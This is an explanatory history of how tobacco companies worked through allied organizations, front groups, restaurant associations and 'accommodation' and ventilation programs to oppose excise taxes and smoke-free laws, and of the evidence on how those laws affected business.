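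The campaign against the FDA relied on arguments that had little to do with cigarettes. In 1995 Citizens for a Sound Economy ran radio advertisements called "Death by Regulation", which blamed the agency's slow approval of medicines for needless deaths. The group also opposed money for a new FDA building. According to a Philip Morris draft plan from that October, the company hoped a "broad non-tobacco-based attack" on the agency would convince moderates in Congress that the FDA was failing at its main job. They could then vote to take away its power over tobacco without appearing to do the cigarette makers a favor. Patients' groups had already been complaining about slow approvals for years.

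In 1999 someone at Philip Morris asked whether the group was worth the money. The company's vice president for federal government affairs replied that the group had produced several thousand calls to Congress about the federal lawsuit against the industry. That July, Congress refused the Justice Department's request to fund the case. The government found the money in other departments' budgets and sued in September.

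### Beer, gasoline and cigarettes

The companies had an argument against excise taxes that appealed to the left. A fixed tax per pack takes a larger share of a poor smoker's income than of a rich one's, and unions and liberal tax reformers had long objected to such taxes for that reason. Brewers, distillers and truckers objected because they paid excise taxes too.

The tobacco companies sometimes let other industries lead the business coalition against excise taxes. In 1988 Oregon voted on a measure to fund college sports by raising the beer tax from 6.4 to 18.4 cents a gallon and the cigarette tax by one cent a pack. Lesch and McCambridge show that the brewers, who had far more to lose, chose the consultants and led the campaign against it. The Tobacco Institute promised a third of the $900,000 budget, and one of its vice presidents wrote that the industry was most effective "working behind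 the scenes". Surveys showed that voters trusted neither beer nor cigarette representatives, so the campaign used its advertising to ask whether college sports mattered more than crime, drug abuse and underfunded schools. The measure lost, with 63% voting against it. Opponents had led by 52% to 42% in March, before the advertising began, so the campaign may only have protected a lead.

The Tobacco Institute wanted to appear less corporate in the federal tax fight, so in 1989 it formed the Consumer Tax Alliance, a coalition of labor unions and public interest groups. The alliance argued that Congress should tax corporations and the rich instead, and its television advertisements were about gasoline and alcohol. It got most of its money from tobacco companies, though it rarely disclosed this, and another 12.5% from four alcohol companies. Only two people could sign its checks, a Tobacco Institute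 official and the lawyer for the institute's joint committee with the unions.

David Wilhelm, the alliance's director, came from Citizens for Tax Justice, a liberal group that had opposed excise taxes on principle. He had told Levin that reformers would be "crazy" to turn down the tobacco companies' help. But when a West Virginia radio host asked in 1990 how the alliance was funded, Wilhelm listed the unions on its board. The unions had other reasons to work with the industry. According to Levin, the Tobacco Institute secretly paid for a program that trained sheet metal workers to detect indoor pollutants, which provided jobs for a union ally and drew attention away from secondhand smoke.

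The alliance's own polls found that opposition to higher excise taxes rose from 55% to 66% in the places where its first advertisements ran. Congress raised the taxes anyway in October 1990, doubling the beer tax and adding eight cents a pack to the cigarette tax, half the increase the industry had feared. The alliance may have contributed to the smaller increase, but no document shows that it did.

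The industry's partnership with liberal tax reformers outlasted the alliance. In 1994 Citizens for Tax Justice was in a coalition with Philip Morris and the National Association of Manufacturers, which it would normally have opposed in a tax debate. The coalition opposed any increase in tobacco taxes.

### Proposition 188

In 1994, Philip Morris backed a California petition for Proposition 188 under the name Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. Signers could easily have taken this for an anti-smoking campaign. The measure would have created weak statewide restrictions and preempted the stricter rules that many towns had already passed. It would also have displaced the state's new workplace smoking law before that law took effect.

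With the help of a misleading name, the petition gathered enough signatures to reach the November ballot. Health groups then spent the campaign telling voters that Philip Morris was behind it, and about 71% voted no. In the terms of the worked example, voters who learned who the sponsor was stopped treating the measure as a sign of what health-minded Californians wanted.

But exposure does not always defeat the industry. In 2012 tobacco companies supplied most of the money for a coalition called Californians Against Out Of Control Spending, which opposed a new cigarette tax. Local leaders of Americans for Prosperity, one of the two successors to Citizens for a Sound Economy, spoke for the coalition in the media. Voters rejected the tax by less than one percentage point.

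### Civil liberties and civil rights

The ACLU had its own reasons to defend smokers' privacy, which makes its case harder to judge. The journalist Morton Mintz, in Nieman Reports' *The ACLU and the Tobacco Companies*, put Philip Morris's gifts to the ACLU at $500,000 between 1987 and 1992. The ACLU's executive director, Ira Glasser, often pointed out that this was less than half of one percent of its revenue. He said that there was no quid pro quo and that the ACLU accepted no money with conditions that would compromise its principles.

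Internal memos complicate this defense. In 1991 Lewis Maltby, who ran the ACLU's task force on workplace rights, told Glasser that Philip Morris gave "only earmarked money for workplace rights". John Fahs, a former ACLU employee who copied the files and wrote a book about them, alleged that the two largest cigarette makers supplied more than 90% of the task force's budget. If so, money that hardly mattered to the ACLU as a whole was sustaining a task force that campaigned for laws to protect employees who smoked off duty.

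But Maltby did not simply do what the donor wanted. In another memo he noted that Philip Morris "would clearly love" the ACLU to defend smoking at work wherever it did not expose other people. He warned that the ACLU had not thought through what non-smokers were entitled to, and that the reaction to such a position would be "far worse" than the criticism it was already getting. On tobacco advertising, Glasser insisted that the ACLU was interested in the First Amendment and not in tobacco. Mintz was not a neutral observer. He had left the ACLU over the tobacco money after about 40 years as a member, and anti-tobacco groups had sponsored his earlier report on the subject. Still, his main complaint is hard to answer. The ACLU did not tell its roughly 300,000 members about the grants, and even Burt Neuborne, a former legal director who defended taking the money, said, "Sure, they should disclose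 it."

Cigarette makers also gave money for decades to African American organizations, including the NAACP and the National Urban League. The donations remain an issue because menthol cigarettes sell especially well to Black smokers. Glantz (2023), in *High tobacco industry influence increased in US in 2023*, criticizes the civil rights leader Al Sharpton for opposing menthol bans while refusing to disclose how much tobacco money he and his National Action Network receive. Sharpton argues that a ban would give police another reason to stop Black people, a concern that does not depend on who funds him. Organizations that took tobacco money can also come to support a menthol ban, as the NAACP has.

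### Which of these were front groups?

Critics have called almost all of these organizations front groups. The term covers separate questions: who created an organization, who directs it, who pays for it, and whether its members would hold the same view without the money.

| Organization | Creator | Who directed its tobacco work | Tobacco money | View held independently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get Government Off Our Back | RJ Reynolds and its public relations firm | The same firm | Paid for the coalition | By many members |
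| Consumer Tax Alliance | Tobacco Institute | Largely the institute, which controlled the checks | Most of the budget | By the unions and tax reformers |
| Citizens for a Sound Economy | David Koch and Richard Fink | Its own staff, in close contact with Philip Morris | At least $5.3 million over 12 years | Yes |
| ACLU workplace task force | ACLU | ACLU staff, in consultation with donors | Over 90% of the budget, according to Fahs | Yes, on off-duty privacy |

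Only Get Government Off Our Back and the Consumer Tax Alliance meet the narrow definition of a front group, because the industry created both and hid its role. The alliance is the less obvious case, because its members were real organizations that believed what they said. But the Tobacco Institute decided that excise taxes would be their priority and spent money to bring that about.

An organization that shares its sponsor's beliefs can still be a front, since sponsors naturally recruit people who already agree with them. But the shared belief limits what the sponsor's money can change. Americans for Tax Reform, another of the 39 members, "opposes all tax increases as a matter of principle", according to Tobacco Tactics. It would presumably have opposed cigarette taxes without tobacco money, so the money could pay for more staff and advertising but is unlikely to have changed its position.

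Michael Siegel, a tobacco-control researcher, thought his own side had stopped distinguishing front groups from other opponents. He had served on the board of Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, which published a list of the industry's "front groups and allies". In *Challenging Dogma (Post #4)* (2005), Siegel wrote that his years in the movement had taught him to assume that any group opposing tobacco control was probably a front. He proposed calling a group a front only if the industry created it or is its main funder, the group hides this, and it serves the industry's interests rather than any real interests of its own.

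By this standard, Siegel argued, the list was wrong to include the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which both favor limited government. The industry had not founded either group and was not their main funder, and Cato disclosed its tobacco donations on its website. Both had also attacked the 1998 settlement between the states and the cigarette makers, which Siegel believed protected the largest companies from competition. In *Suggestions for Additions/Deletions to ANR Front Group Inventory* (2005), he proposed that no group should count as a front if it calls the tobacco companies white-collar criminals. He also nominated himself for the list because he had once received $1,000 from a law firm that worked for RJ Reynolds.

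Siegel was right that the label had become an accusation people could make with little evidence. The list included FORCES, a smokers' rights group, although it described the industry's documents as "inconclusive" about whether tobacco companies funded the group. But his criteria apply to an organization as a whole, so they don't cover what an independent organization may do in a particular campaign. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a tobacco-funded member of Get Government Off Our Back, had its own reasons for opposing regulation, but its name still helped RJ Reynolds conceal who had organized the coalition.

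Siegel also applied his criteria to the industry's opponents. The Citizens' Commission to Protect the Truth filed court briefs in support of the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity, and Siegel classed it as a front group because the foundation was its main funder and it had hidden or played down the fact. (The same foundation paid for Apollonio's part in the study of Get Government Off Our Back, which the published article discloses.)

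Some watchdogs now distinguish between the two kinds of ally. Expose Tobacco's *Tobacco Industry Allies* labels the Alliance of Australian Retailers a "front group" and the Adam Smith Institute, a London think tank, a "third party". The American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *What Are Tobacco Industry Front Groups and Allies?* still profiles both kinds together, but says only that the industry "sometimes" funds them.

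## Why did restaurant and bar associations oppose smoke-free laws?

Most of the groups in the last section had no money at stake when a town restricted smoking, but restaurant owners believed they did, because customers who smoked might eat elsewhere. The owners' complaints were often the sincere worries of local businesses, and legislators could take them as such. But beginning in Beverly Hills, California, in 1987, cigarette makers helped organize the complaints and supplied many of the figures in them.

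### Beverly Hills

The Beverly Hills city council proposed to ban smoking in most restaurants, which only Aspen, Colorado, had done before. Nobody publicly opposed the ordinance at its first reading. Before the second, according to *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000), the Tobacco Institute hired a political consultant, Rudy Cole, to create the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association, and the institute's regional director, Ron Saldana, warned restaurant owners and the Chamber of Commerce about the ordinance. Saldana rarely testified at such hearings himself because, he said, "I lose all credibility" once people know whom he represents. Cole spoke for the new association instead, and nobody disclosed the institute's role.

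The council passed the ordinance unanimously anyway, and the ban began on April 3. Within days the association had surveyed about 30 of the city's 125 restaurants and told the council that they had lost 30% of their customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Restaurateurs Say Smoking Ban Is Eating Into Business* gives some owners' estimates of their losses, including 11.4% at La Famiglia and 50% at Romeo and Juliet. The council replied that a weekend was too short to judge.

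The association also sued. It argued that the ordinance exempted hotel restaurants and so gave them a monopoly on serving smokers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Declines to Review Smoking Ban in Beverly Hills* (1987). The courts refused to stop the ban, and the Tobacco Institute paid the legal bills. But in July the council let restaurants set aside up to 40% of their seats for smokers, behind dividing walls. A newly elected majority dropped the wall requirement the following April. Glantz and Balbach point out that the July version was still the strongest such law in California.

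Health groups did not check the 30% figure at the time. When UCSF researchers later examined sales tax records, they found no such fall during the ban and no recovery after it ended. The National Cancer Institute's *The Role of Public Policy Change in Tobacco Control* reports a gain of 2.4%. By then the Tobacco Institute had used the claim in an advertisement to restaurant owners elsewhere: "What if they passed a law that took away 30% of your business?" The advertisement also cited a Gallup poll in which almost 20% of Americans said they would not visit a restaurant that prohibited smoking. It did not mention people who might eat out more often if restaurants were smoke-free.

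Some of the owners may still have been right about their own restaurants. Romeo and Juliet stopped serving food at 10:30 p.m. and then put on live entertainment, so it could have lost late-night smokers to an exempt hotel even if the city's total didn't change. Owners also knew that the association was suing to stop the ban, which gave them a reason to give a high number in its survey. In November 1988 the association's president, Bob Spivak, told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that "Business is good" and that restaurants had permanently lost some customers but had found new ones.

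Barry Fogel, another president of the association, gave a fuller account in 1994, when he supported a plan to make New York City's restaurants smoke-free. SourceWatch's *Beverly Hills Restaurant Association* reproduces his statement. "There was no Beverly Hills Restaurant Association before the smokefree ordinance," he wrote, and the tobacco industry had organized it. The industry had even flown members by Lear jet to Rancho Mirage, another California city, to testify against a similar proposal. Fogel regretted taking part. He had made his own restaurants smoke-free in 1991, after learning that secondhand smoke caused cancer, and said that his sales had since risen. (He misremembered the year of the ordinance as 1988.)

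The association was a front group in the narrow sense, since the Tobacco Institute created it and hid its role. But it represented 41 restaurant owners, all of whom opposed the ban. It disappeared for many years, then resurfaced in 2007 to fight a ban on smoking at outdoor tables. SourceWatch traced its phone number to Rudy Cole's residential line.

### Philip Morris and its "greatest potential ally"

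Philip Morris was impressed by how the Beverly Hills ordinance had been weakened and planned to use the same method abroad. Its planners called the hospitality industry "our greatest potential ally", but "not necessarily a natural partner". Most restaurants and hotels did not sell the company's cigarettes and had few other business ties to it. The company therefore had to convince owners that smoking bans would cost them money, and it offered its Accommodation Program as the alternative.

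By the early 2000s tobacco companies were funding and working with more than 65 hospitality groups in the United States. These included the National Restaurant Association, several state restaurant associations and the National Licensed Beverage Association, which represented bars. The New Hampshire Lodging and Restaurant Association, for example, took money from Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds and opposed a 2001 bill to end smoking in the state's restaurants. The bill stalled in a committee that had earlier recommended it.

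Where the tobacco industry could not find a willing association, it created one or enlarged a weak one. In New York it funded a small tavern association, which campaigned against local smoking laws under four names and lobbied for a state law that would preempt the local ones. Working through the association also let the companies get around the state's lobbying limits and disclosure rules. In California, Philip Morris hired a firm called the Dolphin Group to set up a network of business and restaurant groups. The industry created the Sacramento Restaurant and Merchant Association in a city that already had a real Sacramento Restaurant Association. According to Glantz and Balbach, the real association had served with health charities on the task force that drafted proposals for stronger smoking rules there.

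Philip Morris's payments in Europe were small compared with its spending on the National Smokers Alliance, into which it had put most of the $42 million. In 1994 it paid $200,000 to HORECA, an international association of hotels, restaurants and cafes, for its magazine, management courses, two campaigns and membership dues. It also paid the International Hotel Association $60,000 for membership and spent $160,000 on a pilot project with the association in Hyatt hotels. The International Hotel Association had consultative status with the United Nations, so its position papers could reach officials who would have been wary of papers from a cigarette company.

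Philip Morris gave a smaller sum, $20,000, to HOTREC, which lobbied European Union institutions for 12 national hotel and restaurant associations. In 1993 HOTREC was preparing a policy document that would include a section on smoking in public places, and its secretary general welcomed the company's help. Philip Morris also planned to provide studies showing that smoking rules raised businesses' costs, although HOTREC had not yet taken a position. HOTREC and its members did "not feel comfortable with being publicly associated" with Philip Morris, so they asked it to give the money in the name of its food business, Kraft Jacobs Suchard, or to keep its own name off the materials. This suited Philip Morris, which wanted HOTREC to look independent.

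These sums probably helped associations that were already inclined to oppose new rules but lacked the staff or studies to argue about smoke. They were too small to have bought the opinions of whole national trades. The company's worldwide plan for 1996 also included creating national hospitality associations in countries that had none and encouraging them to join HORECA.

### Did smoke-free laws reduce sales?

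Restaurants open and close all the time, and their sales vary with the season and the economy. Measuring a smoke-free law's effect therefore requires actual sales figures from several years before and after it, and a comparison with places that had no such law. In Brookline, Massachusetts, for example, a smoking ban took effect in July 1994, and restaurant sales fell by 2.5% between the second and third quarters of that year. But sales had fallen similarly in the same months of earlier years, and they also fell in four comparison cities.

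In *Summary of Studies Assessing the Economic Impact of Smoke-Free Policies*, Scollo and Lal (2004) graded the Brookline study and many others on whether they used objective measures such as tax receipts, covered several years before and after the law, tested for underlying trends, and controlled for the state of the economy. All 21 studies that met these standards found no loss. The studies that found a loss mostly relied on owners' predictions or impressions, and most had money from the tobacco industry or its allies. None of the studies with other funding found a loss. However, two of the customer surveys that the industry's side paid for also reported no harm.

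The tobacco-control side had interests too. Scollo and Lal worked at a tobacco-control center in Melbourne, and health agencies paid for many of the studies they rated highly, including the one in Brookline. Funding could have influenced the results on both sides, but anyone can obtain the tax records and repeat the calculation, which is not possible with an owner's guess about next year's trade.

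Later reviews mostly agree that smoke-free laws do not hurt business. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, a US government task force examined two reviews covering more than 170 studies from 1988 to 2012 and found no harm to restaurants, bars or tourist businesses. *State of the evidence on economic impacts of smoke-free policies* found that only 13 of 37 tourism studies had designs rigorous enough to show cause and effect. Studies that reported losses often had weak methods, such as asking hotel managers for their impressions without checking their accounts.

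Bars had more reason to worry than restaurants, since many of their customers came to drink and smoke rather than to eat. Some of the local studies in Scollo and Lal suggest how a healthy total can conceal losses among bars:

- In Chico, California, sales at places licensed to serve alcohol rose by 10.3% in 1997, the year bars there went smoke-free. All the growth came from places that served only beer and wine. Sales at those that also served liquor kept falling, as they had since 1995.
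- In Corvallis, Oregon, a ban in bars had no measurable effect on total alcohol sales. But some smokers moved to bars nearby, and a few establishments lost a little of their revenue from video poker.
- In Ottawa, the number of bars and restaurants grew by 33 after a 2001 ban, while beer sales fell by 10% and more bars became insolvent. The city was also losing business travelers and technology jobs at the time.

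These cases do not prove that a smoking law closed any bar, or that every bar was safe. *Clearing the haze*, an economic commentary, argues that early debates neglected the costs and that newer studies show losses at bars, restaurants and casinos. *Smoke-Free Law Associated With Higher-Than-Expected Taxable Retail Sales for Bars and Taverns* found that bars in Washington State sold more after its law than earlier trends predicted. In New York City, tax receipts from bars and restaurants were up 8.7% a year after its law, according to *The case for clean indoor air*, but Scollo and Lal list the city's figures among those that do not control for the economy. The industry wrongly predicted losses of 20% or 30% across the whole trade. Smaller losses at particular bars, especially those that depended on smokers or gambling, are much more plausible.

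### The owners' case

Many owners could not have known what the tax data would show, and their trade associations kept telling them to expect the worst. They could also point to cases where a local ban had sent customers elsewhere. *No More Butts About It*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a senior executive of the company that ran the Coco's and Carrows restaurants as saying that when Sacramento banned smoking, "we clearly lost business" to two coffee shops just outside the city limit.

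This also helps to explain why owners did not go smoke-free by themselves if it cost them nothing. Smokers can walk next door if only one restaurant on a street bans smoking, but if all of them do, a smoker who wants to eat out has nowhere else to go, and most will probably put up with it. An owner could therefore have been right to fear acting alone, or a ban in one small city, while having little to fear from a law that covered every competitor. The Tobacco Institute ignored this distinction in its advertisement, which used the fear of losing customers to rivals against state laws as well as local ones.

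Other owners objected on principle. The manager of a Santa Ana restaurant with separate dining rooms for smokers and non-smokers told the newspaper, "I prefer offering a choice." The owners in Beverly Hills complained that the council had not consulted them when it drafted the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Restaurateurs Sue*. Sales figures cannot settle this objection, because owners may want to set the rules on their own premises even if a different rule would earn them more.

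The better answer to the industry's talk of satisfying all customers was that it left out the staff. By the mid-1990s, about 65% of other indoor workers in the United States had a smoke-free workplace, but only 36% of food service workers did, according to the National Cancer Institute. Waiters could look for another job, but that was harder than it was for smokers to look for another restaurant.

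Politicians often found the owners more persuasive than the data. For *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke*, Bryan-Jones and Chapman (2006) interviewed 21 politicians, officials, campaigners and others in New South Wales, Australia, which had banned smoking in restaurants in 2000 but not in bars and clubs. By then the Australian Hotels Association, which represented pubs and acknowledged receiving tobacco industry support, and the clubs' association had replaced the cigarette makers as the main public opponents of smoking bans. Most interviewees attributed the associations' influence to political donations, but two political advisors attributed it to the threat of lost jobs instead. One remarked that an industry lobbyist's forecast counted for less than a relative "who has his entire business attached to a pub".

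In 2005 the state finally set July 2007 as the date for a smoking ban in bars and clubs. After more lobbying by the hospitality industry, it still allowed smoking in spaces that were up to 75% enclosed.

### California's restaurants change sides

The California Restaurant Association, which represented the owners of about 10,000 restaurants, had fought smoking rules for years. In June 1990 its board voted 90 to 0 to support a statewide ban in restaurants, as long as it also covered every other public place. The Los Angeles Times' *Restaurants Call for Smoking Ban in Public Places* quotes the association's lawyer, who said the board had once seen smoking as a moral question that was none of its business. The board now accepted "beyond a reasonable doubt" that secondhand smoke was a health problem, especially for employees. The association also disliked different rules in neighboring cities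 because they gave some restaurants an unfair advantage.

Anti-smoking groups were pleased but suspicious. The association insisted on a ban everywhere "without exception or exclusion", and it may have known the legislature would refuse. If legislators did act, they might pass a weak compromise that overrode stronger local laws.

The association's next actions suggest that it meant what it said. In 1992 it endorsed a bill by Assemblyman Terry Friedman to ban smoking in all enclosed workplaces, and it cosponsored the version that became law in 1994. Glantz and Balbach write that it was also motivated by fear of compensation claims from employees made ill by smoke. The association opposed a rival bill, backed by the tobacco industry, that would have allowed smoking wherever ventilation met a certain standard. The equipment would have been too expensive for small restaurants, and the bill might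 not have protected owners from lawsuits. Other hospitality and tourism groups stayed on the tobacco industry's side.

The association endorsed Friedman's bill only after he added a clause preempting local smoking laws, because restaurants wanted every competitor to follow the same strict rule. The cigarette makers also wanted a state law that preempted local ones, but they wanted a weak law that no town could strengthen. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights opposed the bill because of the clause, fearing that the tobacco industry would later weaken the ban and keep the preemption. The ban survived, but California's towns passed fewer tobacco laws of all kinds afterward.

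When the Beverly Hills council considered a stricter law than the new state one, a hotel manager warned that European and Asian visitors would stay away and that the city could lose $7 million in hotel revenue. The council voted the plan down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BEVERLY HILLS : Council Rejects Strict Anti-Smoking Law*. But its members, all non-smokers, agreed to press neighboring cities for a regional ban, which would keep smokers from simply driving to the next town.

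### Divisions in Europe

HOTREC faced the same problem across national borders when the European Union debated smoke-free policy between 2007 and 2009. *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy* quotes a tobacco industry representative who said that HOTREC was "between a rock and a hard place". Members in countries with weak or no smoke-free laws generally opposed the policy, while those in countries that already had a full ban were usually willing to support it. They had adjusted to the ban and had little reason to want their foreign competitors exempt from one.

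Tobacco companies asked other business organizations to join them, but were often refused. In the websites and written submissions of groups that opposed the policy, the study found only one link between the tobacco industry and an outside organization, the German employers' confederation. Even some ventilation companies, which stood to sell equipment if smoking rooms remained legal, refused contact with cigarette makers. But business groups met tobacco representatives privately to exchange information, much as HOTREC had accepted Philip Morris's money in 1993 on condition that its name did not appear.

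The refusals may also have been easy because little was at stake. The European Union could only recommend smoke-free laws to its members, and a tobacco industry representative recalled that the pressure eased once it was clear that nothing binding would follow.

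## What did "accommodation" programs put in place of smoking bans?

Restaurant owners could argue against a smoking ban more easily if they had an alternative. From 1989 Philip Morris offered them one called "accommodation," in which smokers and non-smokers share a venue through courtesy, separate sections or ventilation. This reversed the industry's earlier policy. In 1978 it had defeated a California ballot measure that would have created separate smoking and non-smoking sections. That measure was milder than what Philip Morris later recommended, since it didn't call for ventilation.

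### Operation Downunder

The change began in June 1987, when Philip Morris executives, lawyers and consultants met at a resort on Hilton Head Island to decide what to do about secondhand smoke. They called the exercise Operation Downunder, after the company's Australian vice chairman, Bill Murray. According to meeting notes quoted in SourceWatch's *Operation Downunder*, the participants thought they could not tell the public that secondhand smoke was safe, and they expected the issue to have a "devastating effect on sales". Their 116 ideas included buying an insurance company and organizing "spontaneous" protests. They also considered letting politicians ban smoking in elevators, as a "costless compromise".

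By late 1987 Philip Morris had a proposal for the other cigarette makers. The companies would present smoke as an annoyance, help organizations that were considering restrictions, support laws requiring the "equal accommodation" of smokers, and leave arguments about the science to scientists. The rest of the proposal depended on calling smoke an annoyance, because customers can settle an annoyance by sitting at different tables, but separate tables don't protect a waiter whose health is at risk. The operational plan, *Overview of Operation Downunder* (1988), included passing a law among its methods, but its central aim was to prevent government intervention.

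Some histories credit the Tobacco Institute with Downunder, but the institute's staff argued against its main proposal. Sparber (1987) told the institute's president in *Memo from Peter Sparber to Samuel D Chilcote, Jr* that equal accommodation laws were too much of a compromise. In a memo from that November, which SourceWatch excerpts, he wrote that such laws "would give our adversaries what they have been unable to achieve for themselves". He also doubted that talking about annoyance would make people forget about health, since 68% of adults already thought secondhand smoke was probably harmful. In the institute's experience, companies that reconsidered their smoking rules tended to make them stricter. Mozingo, Lewis and Kloepfer (1988) wanted more research in *Operation Downunder* before anyone carried out the plan.

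The institute eventually decided against it, fearing that it would draw attention to smoking in public places and make restrictions harder to oppose. This was reasonable for a lobby that claimed to be defeating most smoking bills, because offering a compromise would concede more than it expected to have to. Philip Morris was less confident that the bills would keep failing.

### The Pittsburgh trial

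Philip Morris went ahead alone and launched its Accommodation Program in June 1989 in Pittsburgh, which had just passed a law restricting smoking in public places. Businesses that joined could put a sign on the door that read "Smokers and Non-Smokers Welcome". Above the words was a symbol resembling the yin-yang, half red and half green, with a lit cigarette in the green half. The company recruited about 100 restaurants and advertised the program on 50 billboards and in almost every local publication.

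The trial cost $2 million to $4 million, or $20,000 to $40,000 for each restaurant. Philip Morris's papers suggest that it was mostly interested in testing a campaign to make smoking socially acceptable, which it could then use elsewhere. An early analysis had instead concluded that the company wanted to confuse businesses about the new law, which required no-smoking signs in some areas.

Guy Smith, the vice president for corporate affairs, was pleased that the program had the company's opponents "all tied up in their underwear because it is so difficult to criticize". Health groups risked looking intolerant if they attacked a sign that welcomed everybody, whereas they could easily attack a company for opposing every restriction.

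Philip Morris then took the program to other American cities. Before the 1996 Olympics, it promoted Atlanta as a "Model City of Accommodation", with signs in almost 1,000 businesses, according to *Smoke Rings*, a study of tobacco and the Olympic Games. A quarter of the city's restaurants enlarged their smoking areas. The company presented the program as hospitality toward visitors, but internally it also said the program offered "new advertising opportunities".

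### Courtesy of Choice

Philip Morris introduced an international version, Courtesy of Choice, at a hotel industry congress in Sydney in October 1994. A company manager called the launch a success because hoteliers were treating Courtesy of Choice as "a hospitality initiative, not a tobacco program!" As with the voluntary advertising codes, the company hoped self-regulation would persuade governments not to legislate.

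Schneider, Sebrié and Fernández (2011), in *The so-called "Spanish model"*, describe three programs that the company was running by the end of the decade:

- Courtesy of Choice set up smoking and non-smoking areas, with ventilation to keep the smoke apart.
- Traditional Hospitality was meant to make small restaurants, cafes and bars more comfortable for everyone without separating smokers from non-smokers.
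- A Smoking Place provided smoking lounges in large public spaces such as airports.

Philip Morris planned and paid for the programs, and the international hotel and restaurant association ran them with public relations firms and ventilation experts. The programs grew from 460 sites in nine countries in 1995, costing about $1 million, to 8,357 sites in 47 countries in 1999, costing $15 million.

This still came to fewer than 180 sites per country, and Spain alone had some 350,000 bars and restaurants. The programs therefore can't have made much difference to the air most customers breathed. But Philip Morris wanted to impress legislators, so it included the restaurants of the Belgian and Dutch parliaments and of the European Parliament in Strasbourg.

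According to a 1999 company report, smoking bans would keep spreading, they damaged the business, and accommodation programs could prevent them. British American Tobacco thought the same, and *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* quotes one of its documents, which called accommodation a "route to avoid smoking bans". In China the company tried to train hospitality groups to lobby for self-regulation.

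Philip Morris's best example was Costa Rica. In 1995 the industry weakened a proposed law there, so that the final version allowed smoking areas even in cinemas and medical centers. When the president of the Congress introduced a stricter bill in 1998, the company planned to have a well-known hotelier or restaurateur praise Courtesy of Choice and ventilation engineers brief the committees. The Congress rejected the bill. According to a Philip Morris report from 2000, legislators decided they did not need to intervene because the program had dealt with the problem for almost five years. But this is the company's own account, and the Costa Rican restaurant association claimed the victory for itself.

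The program did not always prevent smoking bans. Uruguay was also taking part by 1999, but in March 2006 it became the first country in the Americas to make all indoor public places and workplaces smoke-free.

### Ventilation

Seating smokers at separate tables does not keep smoke out of the rest of a room, so accommodation programs needed a technical solution to be convincing. In 1990 Philip Morris gave $1 million to a professor at the Virginia Polytechnic Institute to test a system that fed in fresh air slowly at floor level and filtered it. An industry assessment found that nicotine levels would still be so high that smoking indoors "may not be possible". The next year the company and Burson-Marsteller announced that the system cut airborne material from smoke to a tenth of the level an ordinary system left, but they did not mention nicotine. The assessment and the announcement could both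 have been true, since a tenth may still be too much.

For years, the company also avoided claiming that the system protected anyone's health. The website of its Options program, which advised American businesses on ventilation, stated that the program "does not purport to address health effects". Industry research had found that people who cannot see or smell smoke feel they are not exposed to it. Ventilation could therefore reduce complaints without making the air safe, and the industry lobbied engineering bodies for standards based on odor instead of health. The American society of ventilation engineers resisted, and its 1999 standard assumed that nobody was smoking.

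The Black Dog Pub in Toronto became the industry's favorite demonstration. Its ventilation system drew air from the non-smoking section into the smoking section and then outdoors. Roger Jenkins, a chemist whom the industry had often funded, found that the air on the non-smoking side was about as clean as in smoke-free venues. Another researcher, James Repace, later found nine times as many fine particles in the smoking section as outdoors. These findings are compatible, since the system may well have protected customers on the non-smoking side but not staff who served the smokers.

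Ventilation also gave owners their own reason to resist a ban, because a restaurateur who has paid for fans and a partition loses the benefit if the law later forbids smoking. In 2006 British American Tobacco's Mexican subsidiary told owners that spending money on cleaner air would soon pay off, and warned that once a ban had passed it would be "almost impossible to go back". Ten years earlier, British American Tobacco was offering restaurants in Europe tables with built-in smoke filters, sometimes at its own expense. The owner might then have to promote only its brands.

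Philip Morris hoped that ventilation companies would eventually take over the lobbying because they would have equipment to sell, but in the United States they mostly did not. Philip Morris admitted in its 1999 plan that these companies still did not see smoking rooms as a business opportunity. Most American employers found it cheaper to send smokers outside.

### The Spanish model

Until January 2006, Spain had some of the oldest and laxest smoking rules in Europe, according to *Changes in the Prevalence of Tobacco Consumption*. A new law then banned smoking in most workplaces but made exceptions for bars and restaurants. Owners of venues under 100 square meters could choose whether to allow smoking. Larger venues could allow it only in a separate, ventilated area taking up no more than 30% of their space.

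Most owners who had the choice allowed smoking. *Impact of the Spanish Smoking Law on Exposure to Second-Hand Smoke* cites an estimate that only 10–20% of small venues banned it. *Fighting big tobacco in Spain* (García Rada, 2010) reported that smoking continued in 90% of bars and restaurants, and that the tobacco industry was heavily promoting the law abroad as "the Spanish model". A tobacco company attacked Uruguay's new ban with the slogan "Spain and the freedom to choose".

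Schneider and colleagues listed similar laws in other countries in 2011. These are the ones that let owners of small venues allow smoking throughout:

| Place | Years in force (to 2011) | Size limit in square meters | Earlier Philip Morris program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 2006–2010 | 100 | Yes |
| Chile | from 2006 | 100 | Yes |
| Denmark | from 2007 | 40 | Yes |
| Austria | from 2008 | 50, or 80 if the owner could not legally divide the room | No |
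| Most German states | from 2008 | 75, one room only | No |
| Greece | 2009–2010 | 70 | Yes |
| Croatia | from 2009 | 50 | No |
| Switzerland | from 2010 | 80, unless the canton was stricter | No |
| Netherlands | from 2010 | 70, if the owner had no staff | Yes |

The German exemption came from a court. Several states had banned smoking in pubs and restaurants in 2007 and 2008 but allowed separate smoking rooms. Two publicans, in Tübingen and Berlin, complained that their one-room pubs had no space for a smoking room. They said about 70% of their customers smoked and would go to larger places.

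The court ruled in their favor on July 30, 2008. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints in "ban on smoking" cases successful* (2008) explains that legislators could ban smoking in every pub if they chose, because health was important enough to justify harming business. But by allowing smoking rooms, these states had accepted that the owners' interests should count too, so they could not put the heaviest burden on the pubs least able to adapt. Until the states changed their laws, the court exempted one-room pubs of up to 75 square meters that served no prepared meals and admitted nobody under 18.

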